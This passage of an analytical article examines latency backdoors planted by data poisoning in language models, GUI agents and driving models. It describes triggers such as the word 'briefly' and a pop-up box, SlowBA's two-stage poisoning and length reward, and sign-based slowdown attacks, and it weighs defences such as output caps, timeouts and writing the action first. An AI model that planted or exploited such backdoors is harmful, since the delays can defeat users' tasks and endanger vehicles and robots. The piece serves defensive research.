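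A user who asks for a terse summary and receives a paragraph instead of a sentence can see that the model did not follow the request, although Li and colleagues conclude that nothing about such a summary looks wrong. The grader had instructions to ignore length, so it could not penalise the one obvious mistake. Users may well put the extra length down to ordinary wordiness, but the experiment did not test this with users.

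The bill also grows proportionally less than the output. The average Multi-LexSum input has 1,108 tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, a request with a 30-token summary costs as much as 1,258 input tokens, and one with a 157-token summary costs as much as 1,893. The bill rises by about 50%, although the output is five times as long.

#### The trigger that honest users type

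In another version of the attack, the trigger is a request for brevity. In the poisoned examples, the attacker replaces "Tersely summarize the above text" with "Briefly summarize the above text" and pairs the new prompt with the long summary. After training, prompts with "briefly" produced outputs 6.8 times as long as those with "tersely" on the 0.6B Qwen model and 7.1 times as long on the 8B model.

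The effect spread to words not in the poisoned data, such as "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly". Language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, so training on one tends to change the response to the others. The reflection backdoor also spread to similar objects, but accidental activation was a side effect there, whereas Li and colleagues chose their trigger so that ordinary users would activate it without the attacker's help.

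The factor of 6.8 overstates the backdoor's own effect. Clean models also wrote considerably more for synonyms of "tersely" than for "tersely" itself, probably because their fine-tuning had tied short summaries to that one word. The poisoned models wrote even more, close to the length of a verbose summary.

The evidence for this trigger is strongest for the two Qwen models on Multi-LexSum. The paper's appendix also lists a rate of 197% for the 12B Gemma model on that dataset, but the figure may be in the wrong table, because it and the accompanying quality scores nearly match the model's results on the news articles.

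Li and colleagues also developed a method to detect and remove such backdoors.

### When the answer arrives

None of these experiments measured how long the triggered outputs took to generate. The table below converts the extra tokens into seconds at 20 ms per token. The figures for *BadThink* come from its single example, and those for Yi and colleagues come from the 7B model on GSM8K.

| Source | Extra text | What ends it | Place of the answer | Extra output time |
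|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Repetition or run-on text | The output limit | First, or missing | 5.5 minutes |
| *BadThink* | General remarks | The end of the learned passage | After the extra text | 3.2 minutes |
| Yi and colleagues | Repeated checks of the solution | The number of steps the trigger calls for | After the extra text | 3.6 or 6.5 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | More detail from the document | The end of a long summary | From the first word | About 3 seconds |

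The attacks can rank differently by time to usable answer than by token count. A person reading a long summary can start at once and stop when they have learned enough, so the extra 3 seconds may not delay them, but software that needs the complete summary has to wait. If a P-DoS output begins with the answer, a system that acts on the first words is hardly delayed, despite the 16,000 wasted tokens. A BadReasoner output has only a few hundred extra tokens, but they always come before the answer, so all of them delay it.

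The relevance of the extra text affects whether anyone notices it, but not how long it delays the output. If a driving model wrote 300 tokens correctly checking that it should brake, the command would come just as late as after 300 tokens of a funny story.

The backdoors also differ in who sets them off. An attacker normally has to get the rare phrase in *BadThink* or the repeated word in *BadReasoner* into the prompt, which may be difficult in a car or a robot. A synonym backdoor needs no attacker once the model is in use, because ordinary users can set it off with a word such as "briefly". People who ask for a brief answer are more likely than others to be in a hurry. However, the experiments with "briefly" covered only summaries of lawsuits, and nobody has yet tested such a trigger in a system with a deadline.

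## An experiment with a screen-operating agent rewarded for length

A screen-operating agent is a model that uses a computer roughly as a person does. It receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "sign up for me", writes out its reasoning, and outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. Then it receives the next screenshot. Delay matters because login codes expire, pages change and online forms time out.

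In *SlowBA* (March 2026), Li, Lan and colleagues planted a latency backdoor in GUI-R1, a screen-operating agent. GUI-R1 is an open vision-language model with 3 billion weights. They believe this is the first attack on the speed of such agents. Unlike the researchers behind the driving and text experiments, they also timed the responses.

The trigger is a pop-up box. On web pages, it is a request to show notifications, with the site's name filled in. On desktop and phone screens, it is a notice about a restart or a system update. Thirty computer science students and engineers looked at 50 screenshots with the trigger and judged only about 6% of them abnormal. Real sites often show such boxes, so a legitimate one might activate the backdoor by accident.

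The attacker fine-tunes the agent and then publishes it on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Once somebody is using the agent, the attacker can influence what appears on the screen but can't see or change the user's instructions.

### Training in two stages

The first stage was supervised training, in which the agent learned to imitate example responses. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the reasoning in these examples at great length without changing the final action. Every screenshot in this stage contained the pop-up.

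The second stage is reinforcement learning. The agent writes its own responses, a formula scores them, and training makes responses with high scores more likely. The score depends only on length:

- with the pop-up: reward = a × length / length limit
- without the pop-up, below a threshold length: reward = 0
- without the pop-up, at or above the threshold: reward = − length / length limit.

The agent writes several responses to each screenshot, and the training compares them with one another:

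advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely. If three responses to a triggered screenshot have 200, 400 and 600 tokens, their advantages are −1, 0 and +1, so the agent shifts towards the longest. The reward does not depend on whether the action is right. Li and colleagues relied on the agent's existing ability to choose actions, and a penalty limited how far it could move from the model produced by the supervised stage.

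The constant a should make no difference to training, because it multiplies both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation, and so cancels out of the advantage. But when Li and colleagues tried three values of a with the same threshold, triggered web responses became 276%, 359% and 342% longer. If their code follows the published formulas, these runs effectively repeat one experiment, and chance alone moved the result by up to 83 percentage points. Their main figure for web pages, 359%, is the highest result from the nine settings they tried.

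### What each stage contributes

Li and colleagues trained one version of the agent with each stage alone and compared both with the full attack on web pages. These are the average response lengths in tokens:

| Training | With the pop-up | Without the pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 830 | 779 |
| Reinforcement stage only | 139 | 129 |
| Both stages | 722 | 158 |

After supervised training alone, the agent gave long responses on every page, so an owner would notice the slowness at once. With reinforcement alone, its responses stayed short. Reinforcement can only favour responses that the agent already produces sometimes, and an agent that normally writes about 130 tokens presumably almost never writes 700. The supervised stage made long responses common, and the reinforcement stage then confined them to screens with the pop-up.

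That doesn't mean a backdoor of this kind always needs reinforcement learning. The supervised stage contained no ordinary screenshots with short responses, so it didn't teach the agent to respond differently when the trigger was absent. *BadThink* and BadReasoner, described in the previous section, mixed clean and triggered examples and clearly separated the two with supervised training alone. Li and colleagues adapted VisualTrap, an older supervised attack on screen agents, to use their long responses, but it shortened web responses by 0.14%. VisualTrap also used a different trigger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

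It is also unclear why ordinary responses became so short. On ordinary pages, the penalty applied only above about 1,000 tokens, so the reward did not encourage responses shorter than that. The average still fell from 779 to 158 tokens, about the length of the original agent's responses.

### Length and accuracy

Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the data and tested the full attack on three sets of screenshots. They measured each increase by comparing triggered with untriggered inputs on the same poisoned agent.

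| | Web | Desktop | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in output length | 359% | 257% | 178% |
| Increase in latency | 67% | 143% | 191% |
| Increase in energy | 65% | 31% | 25% |
| Accuracy with the pop-up: poisoned agent | 49.3% | 34.9% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy with the pop-up: clean agent | 60.5% | 35.6% | 41.1% |
| Accuracy without the pop-up: poisoned agent | 63.1% | 33.2% | 38.4% |
| Accuracy without the pop-up: clean agent | 67.5% | 34.4% | 43.6% |

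On desktop screens, the poisoned agent was about as accurate as the clean one, with or without the pop-up. On Android it was about 5 percentage points less accurate in both cases, which suggests that the poisoning lowered accuracy even when the backdoor wasn't triggered. The claim that the backdoor leaves actions intact does not hold on web pages, where the pop-up lowered the poisoned agent's accuracy by 13.8 points. It also lowered the clean agent's accuracy by 7 points, perhaps because it covered part of the page or distracted the agent, so the backdoor accounts for about half of the poisoned agent's loss.

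The test of accuracy was also lenient. Where the reference answer was a single point on the screen, a click within 140 pixels of it counted as correct, and on many pages that is far enough to hit a neighbouring button. Even the clean agent got most desktop and Android actions wrong, so the typical triggered response on those platforms was both late and wrong.

A larger version of the agent, with 7 billion weights, was vulnerable too. On web pages, its triggered responses were 242% longer and took 103% more time. When Li and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, a general vision-language model, with natural objects as triggers, responses were 68% longer and took 45% more time. Training only the part of GUI-R1 that processes images made triggered responses 353% longer, which was almost as effective as training its language model.

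The attack needed a fair amount of poisoned data. When the poisoning rate was lowered from 10% to 5%, the increase in length on web pages fell from 359% to 58%, and at 1% it was 21%. The paper describes the attack as still performing well at 5%, which is true of latency and energy but not of length. The increase in latency rose from 67% to 113%, and the increase in energy from 65% to 104%.

### Buying a train ticket

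Li and colleagues also had the 3-billion-weight agent buy a ticket on 12306.cn, China's railway booking site, in three steps: choosing the train, choosing a seat and submitting the order. The purchase took 8.98 seconds without the pop-up and 15.47 seconds with it, an increase of 72%. At every step the agent added text that was correct but unnecessary, such as a remark about which seats are next to the window.

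This is the paper's most realistic timing because it covers a whole task on a real site. However, it appears to come from a single purchase under each condition, and the paper gives no figure for how much the time varies between attempts. No ticket sold out during the test. The paper cites news reports for the claim that a few seconds' delay can make someone miss out on a ticket.

### Why the timings are hard to trust

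According to the formula in the section on measurement, latency can increase by at most the same percentage as length. But on Android, latency increased by 191% and length by 178%, and at the 5% poisoning rate the percentage increase in latency was almost twice that in length.

The three datasets also imply inconsistent values for the share of normal response time that doesn't depend on output length. Web responses were 4.6 times as long but took only 1.67 times as much time, which implies a share of about 81%. The desktop figures imply 44%, and the Android figures imply a negative share, which is impossible. Differences in screenshot size could explain some of the variation between datasets, but not a negative share.

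Li and colleagues' comparison tests give a sense of how unstable the timing measurements were. Some tests only recompressed the screenshots as JPEG files. Others used Gao and colleagues' verbose images, which hardly lengthened the output in this experiment.

| Test | Change in length | Change in latency |
|---|---|---|
| Recompressed images, Android | −0.1% | −31% |
| Recompressed images, desktop | −0.7% | +16% |
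| Verbose images, desktop | +8% | −24% |
| Verbose images, Android | −4% | −47% |
| Poisoned agent at 5% poisoning, web | +58% | +113% |

A change of 31% in latency with practically no change in length can't come from the amount of text.

Longer responses also did not always take more time in the experiment that separated the two training stages. With reinforcement alone, responses of 129 tokens took 115 seconds on average, while responses of 139 tokens took 46 seconds. The fully poisoned agent took 191 seconds to produce 722 tokens, while the agent from the supervised stage took 165 seconds to produce 830.

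Those absolute times are also far too long for single responses. The ticket purchase needed three responses and finished in 9 seconds, whereas 158 tokens supposedly took 114 seconds in the main web test. Perhaps the reported times were for whole batches of requests. A batch finishes only when its longest response does, so one very long response could delay the batch while barely changing the average length. Other programs running on the same graphics card could also have slowed the responses.

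The energy measurements don't resolve the question. A graphics card that generates text without pause draws fairly steady power, so energy should rise about as much as time. On Android, time rose by 191% and energy by 25%, which suggests that the card spent much of the extra time waiting. In the web test, dividing energy by time gives an average of about 8 watts, for a card that can draw 300. The time and energy measurements therefore can't both describe the same response.

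Li and colleagues rewarded the agent for length because latency is hard to optimise directly. They supported this choice with a correlation of 0.81 between the two, measured on ordinary GUI-R1 outputs of about 140 to 180 tokens. Within that narrow range, length accounts for about 65% of the variation in latency. The triggered web responses averaged 722 tokens, four times the top of the range, so the correlation is weak evidence for how long they took to generate.

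The increase in length still holds despite these problems because it is a count of tokens. On web pages, triggered responses had about 565 extra tokens, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance even if repeated training runs vary by 80 percentage points. The extra tokens must also have taken extra time, though how much is uncertain. The outputs in the correlation test apparently took 1.6 to 2.2 seconds, or about 12 ms per token, which would put the delay at roughly 7 seconds per web response. The ticket purchase suggests about 2 seconds per step. A delay of a few seconds per action is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the latency percentages are too unreliable to rank web, desktop and Android by how much the attack slows them.

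### How a missed time limit becomes a failed task

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on still screenshots, so an action counted as correct however long the agent took to choose it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows how misleading that can be, using agents with no backdoor. In one task, the agent has to click a notification that disappears after 4 seconds. The agent always identified the right target but needed 5.3 seconds. It succeeded in all 100 trials when the notification stayed on screen until the agent acted, and in none when the notification disappeared on schedule.

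In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) count an action as a success only if it is correct and meets the deadline. In their main test, the agent must press one of three keys in response to a prompt that appears briefly. An ordinary agent typically took 567 ms to respond. When the prompt stayed for 500 ms, the agent failed all 42 trials, though it never pressed a wrong key. The researchers then had the same model prepare its possible responses before the prompt appeared, so that it only had to pick one afterwards. It succeeded in 28 of 42 trials. With generous time limits, both versions nearly always succeeded.

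A little extra text could make the agent fail when the time limit was tight. One variant of the agent also predicted what would come next, so it wrote 66 tokens per decision instead of 48 and took 484 ms instead of 411. Each trial required two decisions. With limits of 600 and 650 ms, the ordinary agent still succeeded in some trials, but this variant failed in all of them. By comparison, SlowBA added hundreds of tokens per response.

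*OTora* (2026) describes another attack that makes agents reason excessively while their outputs stay correct. It classes the result as denial of service because the delay breaks timeouts and other limits the service depends on.

A delay can also make an action fail even without a fixed deadline. The agent uses a screenshot to choose where to click, and the screen may change before it clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured this gap over ten desktop tasks with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A backdoor that added a few seconds would give the screen more time to change, and an owner might not notice because the gap already varies so much.

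Chen and Wang tested several changes of this kind. In one, a login code changed 2 seconds after it appeared, and the agent typed the old code in all 100 trials. In another, a banner pushed a button to a new position, and the agent clicked where the button had been. A poisoned agent would be exposed to more such changes, and the failures would look like wrong clicks or typing errors. Someone investigating them would probably check the agent's accuracy first and its speed later, if at all.

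If the ticket site cancelled unfinished orders after a fixed time, the backdoor would change the outcome only if that limit fell between the agent's two completion times, 8.98 seconds without the pop-up and 15.47 seconds with it. With a 12-second limit, for example, the agent would get the ticket without the pop-up and lose it with the pop-up. It would fail either way with a 5-second limit and succeed either way with a 20-second limit. When many people compete for the last seats, there is no such fixed limit, and every extra second lowers the chance of getting a seat.

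Trying again may not help. When Chen and Wang's agent noticed that its target had moved and restarted its reasoning, it took more than twice as long to respond. With a target moving at 2 pixels per second, this extra delay made the agent fail every trial, when it had otherwise succeeded in all of them. A poisoned agent that restarted would probably do worse, because the pop-up might still be on the screen and trigger another long response.

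## Evidence from robots, vehicles and accident investigations

It is not known whether anyone has planted a latency backdoor in a deployed product. Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far, which shows that the attack is possible but not that anyone has used it outside research. A real case could go unrecognised, because an operator who noticed an occasional slow answer would probably blame a busy server or a wordy model.

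Evidence on whether such delays cause harm has to come from other sources. These include an attack that slows a robot's model through its camera, driving tests in which traffic keeps moving while the model computes, and real incidents in which no attacker caused the delay.

### A sign that slows a robot's model

In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) of Michigan Technological University slowed vision-language models by placing readable text in the camera's view. Their attacker can put up a sign but can't change the model or its instructions, and they explicitly exclude poisoned training data. The study therefore shows how long outputs affect such a model's response time, but it doesn't show a backdoor.

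An automated search looked for texts that would make the model's output long. It gave each candidate text to Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, and scored the text by the first 32 tokens of the answer, because certain words there tend to come before a long output. The search recombined parts of the high-scoring texts and let the model finish its answer for only a few top candidates in each round. The successful texts gave the model something to deliberate about that didn't match the scene. In one example, the model went back and forth between the text and the picture many times before choosing an action.

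Han and colleagues then tested the four best texts on Gemma 3 and two reasoning models, Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, using 3,000 new road photographs. Each model had to state a driving decision in one sentence. In a smaller test, they printed a text on A3 paper and filmed it with a robot's camera.

| Model | Response time with the text, as a multiple of normal | Delay exceeded in 5% of cases | Response time with the printed sign |
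|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2.25 to 6.96 | 36.7 s | 2.03 |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 | 29.5 s | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 | 69.5 s | 2.06 |

The top figure, a slowdown of nearly seven times, is a best case for the attacker. It comes from the most effective of the four texts, tested with new photographs but on the same model the search had used to tune the texts. Gemma 3 also seems unusually easy to slow. A plain request to reason step by step made it take 3.5 times as long, compared with about 1.3 times for the other two models. An unrelated paragraph of text changed the average response time of all three models by 4% or less, so just having text in the camera's view is not enough to slow them much.

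One of the texts slowed Gemma 3 by a factor of 16.75 on a subset of 100 photographs, but no text slowed it by a factor of more than 6.96 on the full set. The same text slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.54 on the subset and 2.24 on the full set. The full set is the better guide. For the subset, the researchers divided the average time with the text by the average time without it, which gives a few very slow answers a lot of weight, and the 100 photographs may have been unusually favourable to the attack.

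Help Net Security covered the attack under the headline *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up for over a minute*. That matches the result for Qwen3-VL, which exceeded 69.5 seconds in 5% of triggered cases. Qwen3-VL had the longest delays even though its slowdown factor was well below Gemma 3's, presumably because it reasons at length even without a sign.

These delays also depend on slow generation. In the example response, the model took 47.7 seconds to write 714 tokens, or about 67 ms per token. With the unrelated paragraph in view, it took 8.2 seconds to write 115 tokens, or 71 ms per token. Response time is much closer to proportional to length here than in the SlowBA experiment. At the 1.75 ms per token that NVIDIA reports for Alpamayo-R1, the roughly 600 extra tokens would add only about a second. A model that needs 8 seconds for its short answer is already too slow for an emergency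 on the road.

The test with the printed sign took place in an office, with the sign just under 2 metres from the camera and the robot standing still. The result confirms that the delay still occurs with a real camera and ordinary lighting, but it provides no evidence about collisions. Han and colleagues also counted a slowdown as a success whether or not the driving decision changed, so the slowdown figures don't show how often the late answer was still right.

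### A real car that keeps moving

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had general-purpose AI models drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones. The models received camera images and chose the steering and speed, up to 3.5 metres per second. While the model generated its next command, the car kept following the last one, and braked when that one expired. A safety driver could also brake.

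The four models' median time per command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds. At top speed, a car covers 17 to 78 metres in that time, although a model could choose to drive more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only model to finish the course, on its second attempt, and its car typically drove about 4 metres on an outdated image. The other three models' best attempts covered 45%, 11% and 6% of the course.

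An incident during development shows how a correct answer can fail because it is late. In an early version of the software, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model planned a path from a camera image. The software then rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the path. Nobody was in danger, but a latency backdoor could cause this kind of failure.

DrivingBench doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The models also misread which side of a line of cones to drive on, and a faster model would make that mistake too.

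### Whether a driving system waits for its text

A long output delays a car's actions only if the part that chooses them waits for the text. SimLingo, the driving model in the BLUE study, normally waits. Ling and colleagues ran it repeatedly on simulated routes, with and without the text. Writing the text clearly improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest.

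BLUE, which skips the text on most frames, raised the share of routes completed successfully from 67.3% to 76.2% and made the model 2.54 times faster on average. A backdoor that lengthens the text could not delay the model on frames where the text is skipped. But the component that decides when to skip relies on the main model's internal state, and poisoning might alter that state so that a trigger stops the component from skipping the text. Ling and colleagues did not study poisoned models.

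Other designs run a slow model alongside a fast planner. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier examples. In DriveVLM-Dual, a language model occasionally suggests a rough path to a faster planner, and in AsyncDriver, one supplies guidance as language features. SWIFT's own slow model is a video model that writes no text, but its timing shows what such designs require.

Once a second, SWIFT's slow part starts to update its representation of the traffic, which takes 0.94 seconds. Meanwhile the fast part computes a new path in about 0.11 seconds, using current camera images and the latest finished update. Because the update is always somewhat old, Wang and colleagues train the slow part to anticipate the next 2 seconds. The design works as intended if

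anticipated time ≥ interval between updates + time to compute an update.

Their figures meet the condition with 0.06 seconds to spare, since 2.0 ≥ 1.0 + 0.94. Such a small margin is workable because the video model does about the same amount of computation each time, whereas a language model's running time varies with the length of its output. A language model in the slow role would miss the condition by a wide margin if an irrelevant prefix added 4 seconds.

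The car would still react, because its fast planner would keep getting new images. But the guidance the planner received would be several seconds out of date, and the consequences would depend on how much the planner relied on it.

### Simulated drives with added delay

SimLingo takes 1.4 seconds per frame, yet it completes two thirds of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a standard simulated driving test, because the simulated traffic stands still while the model computes. Ling and colleagues' timings imply that the simulated world ran at about one twenty-eighth of real speed. In a test like this, a latency backdoor that left the model's actions unchanged would make the evaluation take longer but would not lower the score.

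Wang and colleagues show how much the pause matters. In the standard test, SWIFT had a driving score of 80.30 out of 100. They then delayed its commands while the simulated traffic kept moving:

| Added delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 52.12% |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | not listed here |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 0.91% |

With a delay of one second, the system succeeded on only about 2 of 220 routes. The delay in the worked example of an irrelevant prefix was four seconds.

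The added delay apparently applied to every command throughout the drive, whereas a backdoor that fires once causes a single gap. A car that always steers a second late tends to overcorrect and may not even stay in its lane. During a single gap, the car may safely continue on its last path if nothing changes. The driving score also combines the distance completed with penalties for several kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many collisions the delay caused.

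*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) counts collisions in a simulated town. It pairs a slow vision-language model with a small module that updates the car's actions 20 times a second. With the module, collisions with fixed parts of the town fell from 10.3 to 2.2 per kilometre, and departures from the route fell from 25.0 to 4.3. The paper links the high rate of departures without the module to acting on old decisions.

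But the module had been trained to choose better paths as well as to act more often, so the comparison mixes two changes. When the same module acted 10 times a second instead of 20, the car left its route 11.3 times per kilometre instead of 4.3, and completed 82.1% of its routes' length instead of 94.0%. The overall driving score hardly differed. At the higher rate the car drove further, which gave it more chances to make other errors. Acting more often thus helped the car stay on its route, while the paper attributes the better driving score to the module's training.

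*LAVQA* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of one late answer by simulating remote assistance for a self-driving car. A human operator makes a decision for the car, which follows its ordinary planner until the operator responds, then applies the decision. The paper compares collision rates at different delays in three traffic situations, such as merging in front of an oncoming vehicle. Researchers could use the same set-up to test a latency backdoor by replacing the operator's delay with the measured response time of a poisoned model.

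*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) uses a simpler simulator for a robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second. The simulator uses only equations for the robot's position and direction, without simulated cameras or a physics engine, so researchers can try many delays over hundreds of runs within minutes. This simplicity isolates the effect of delay on steering, but leaves out how delay interacts with mistakes in what the robot sees.

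### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline. The delay in this case was a deliberate part of Uber's software and had nothing to do with generated text.

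| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second. |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends. The software sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually. |
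| 0.02 s | The human operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h). |

Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It gave the software time to confirm the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. Uber had introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, but the pause also created a risk that the car would act too late when a hazard was real.

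The NTSB's speed data allow a rough estimate of how much the one-second pause mattered. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 70 km/h. Local police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it could have stopped in just under 21 metres, although any lag in the brakes would have used up the small margin. After the pause, the same braking would have reduced the speed at impact only to about 58 km/h.

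However, the software was not allowed to brake that hard. Its limit was 7 m/s², and it had to build up to that rate gradually. If it had started braking at once within those limits, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 56 km/h. The software also had a rule against braking hard when the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, so removing the pause but keeping this rule would have made little difference.

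The software had lost more time before the pause, in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and recognising the danger. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It then predicted that she would stay still or, if it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, that she would move along the neighbouring lane. These errors delayed its recognition of the danger, so the crash is hard to classify as only a content failure or only a timing failure.

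NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the pause. She had failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risks and its weak supervision of operators. But NTSB also found that the rule against hard braking in unavoidable collisions had increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber changed that rule after the crash.

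The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it still supports the earlier point that a separate, faster controller can prevent an accident when the main system is late.

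### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests, which created a backlog. Waymo says the delayed responses sometimes added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

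A backlog can turn a short check into a long wait even if each check takes no longer than usual. Suppose a company can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive. The queue grows by 30 requests a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays.)

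A car that stops and waits may be safe from a collision but still block others. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that officials at a later city hearing discussed at least three Waymo cars that had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its responses, including those on its hotline for emergency crews. The slow responses probably contributed to these obstructions, although a car can also block a road for other reasons.

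A latency backdoor could produce a similar backlog if many vehicles shared one heavily loaded remote model and met the trigger at the same time. After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively and would need to send fewer requests.

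## Tests of defences

The simplest defences against long outputs are an output cap, which ends generation after a set number of tokens, and a timeout, which ends the wait after a set number of seconds. Both work even if nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor or what triggers it, but the system needs a fallback for when the model is cut off before it answers.

### Caps and timeouts

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* shows how a cap on output length limits the delay. The paper's backdoor keeps a model reasoning until it reaches the cap, which was 4,000 tokens in the main test. Triggered outputs took 106 to 120 seconds on average, compared with 14 to 47 seconds for normal answers. With a cap of 20,000 tokens, nearly all triggered outputs still reached the cap, which would take 9 to 10 minutes at the same speed. A much lower cap would have cut off normal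 answers, since the unpoisoned models already reached 4,000 tokens on up to 14% of problems.

Li and colleagues also tested a lower cap on response length in the SlowBA experiment on screen-operating agents. When they reduced the maximum from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens, the increase in latency on web pages fell from 67% to 49%. Triggered responses averaged only 722 tokens, so the lower cap can have shortened only a few very long ones. The experiment's timings are also unreliable, as described earlier.

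When the answer follows an irrelevant prefix, as in the Liu and colleagues driving experiment, a cap can remove the answer. In the earlier example, a model needs 0.3 seconds to process its input and 20 ms per token, and writes 200 irrelevant tokens before its answer. A cap of 70 tokens stops it after 1.7 seconds, before it reaches the answer. This is better than a late answer only if the system has a safe fallback.

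If it does, the largest cap that leaves time for the fallback is

(deadline − time to start the fallback − queueing and input time) / time per token.

With a deadline of 1.9 seconds and a fallback that takes 0.2 seconds to start, the token limit is (1.9 − 0.2 − 0.3) / 0.02 = 70 tokens. On a machine that needs 99 ms per token, the same 70 tokens would take almost 7 seconds. A timeout is therefore safer for meeting a deadline, because it limits time directly, regardless of the machine's speed. It can also catch delays that involve few tokens, such as a poisoned agent's command to pause the computer.

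A tight limit causes false alarms. If one clean answer in 1,000 exceeds the limit and the model answers every 1.1 seconds, the car will brake unnecessarily about every 18 minutes. Uber introduced its one-second pause because it feared such braking. An attacker could also exploit the fallback, since a trigger that stays in view could make the car stop repeatedly.

#### Putting the action first

A system could instead require the model to write its action first and its explanation afterwards. The controller would then act on "brake" as soon as it arrived, and any story that followed would not delay it. The software can enforce this order by allowing only a fixed list of actions at the start of the output. According to the earlier analysis of the reflection attack, the backdoor takes effect when the model picks the first token of the prefix. This rule would prevent the model from picking that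 token, though this is inferred from how the backdoor works rather than from a test.

The drawback is that the model can't reason in writing before it acts. A model like Alpamayo, which computes its path after its reasoning, would need a different design. Losing the written reasoning may do little harm in some cases. Ling and colleagues found that writing text before acting worsened SimLingo's driving on more routes than it helped.

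#### Limits on a shared service

On a shared server, limits also protect other users and the operator's budget. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, calls resource limits an effective defence against excessive consumption. *Chatter Attack* (2026) suggests that they are only partly effective. It tested several limits in a simulated service against crafted inputs, without a backdoor:

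| Condition | Resource consumption (the paper's RR measure) |
|---|---|
| Normal use | 2.2 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 |
| Attack, limit on requests per user | 16.4 |
| Attack, detection of repeated text | 9.1 |
| Attack, monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 |
| Attack, output cap | 6.2 |

The cap removed about three quarters of the increase but left consumption at nearly three times the normal level. Limiting requests per user barely helped, and it would do even less against a latency backdoor in a car, where one slow answer is enough to cause harm.

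### Reasoning budgets and early stopping

Reasoning models often write more than they need to even without an attack, so researchers have developed many ways to shorten their output. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that set a budget of 15, 30 or 45 words, and training that teaches a model to choose a budget and keep to it. One such training method used up to 40.9% fewer tokens on mathematics problems and raised accuracy by 2.3%.

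A poisoned model may ignore requests to reason briefly. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* tested two prompts that make this request, and a method called NoThinking that makes the model skip its reasoning section. With all three, every triggered output still reached the 4,000-token cap. (The table lists values of about 96 to 131 as average tokens, but given the cap, these must be seconds.) The NoThinking result suggests that the loop can continue outside the reasoning section, so closing that section may not produce an answer.

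Training a model to respect a budget can be difficult even without an attacker. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes trying to train a reasoning model to stop after 20,000 tokens. The researchers cut long reasoning off at that point, added the marker that ends it, and trained the model on the result. In most cases, the model then overran more often. They suspect that the long examples taught it phrases such as "Alternatively", which lead to more reasoning. They also tried training only on the end marker. They eventually chose a budget of 30,000 tokens because the lower one hurt benchmark scores. At 20 ms per token, 30,000 tokens take 10 minutes, so this budget can limit a bill but still allows far too long a delay for a driving decision.

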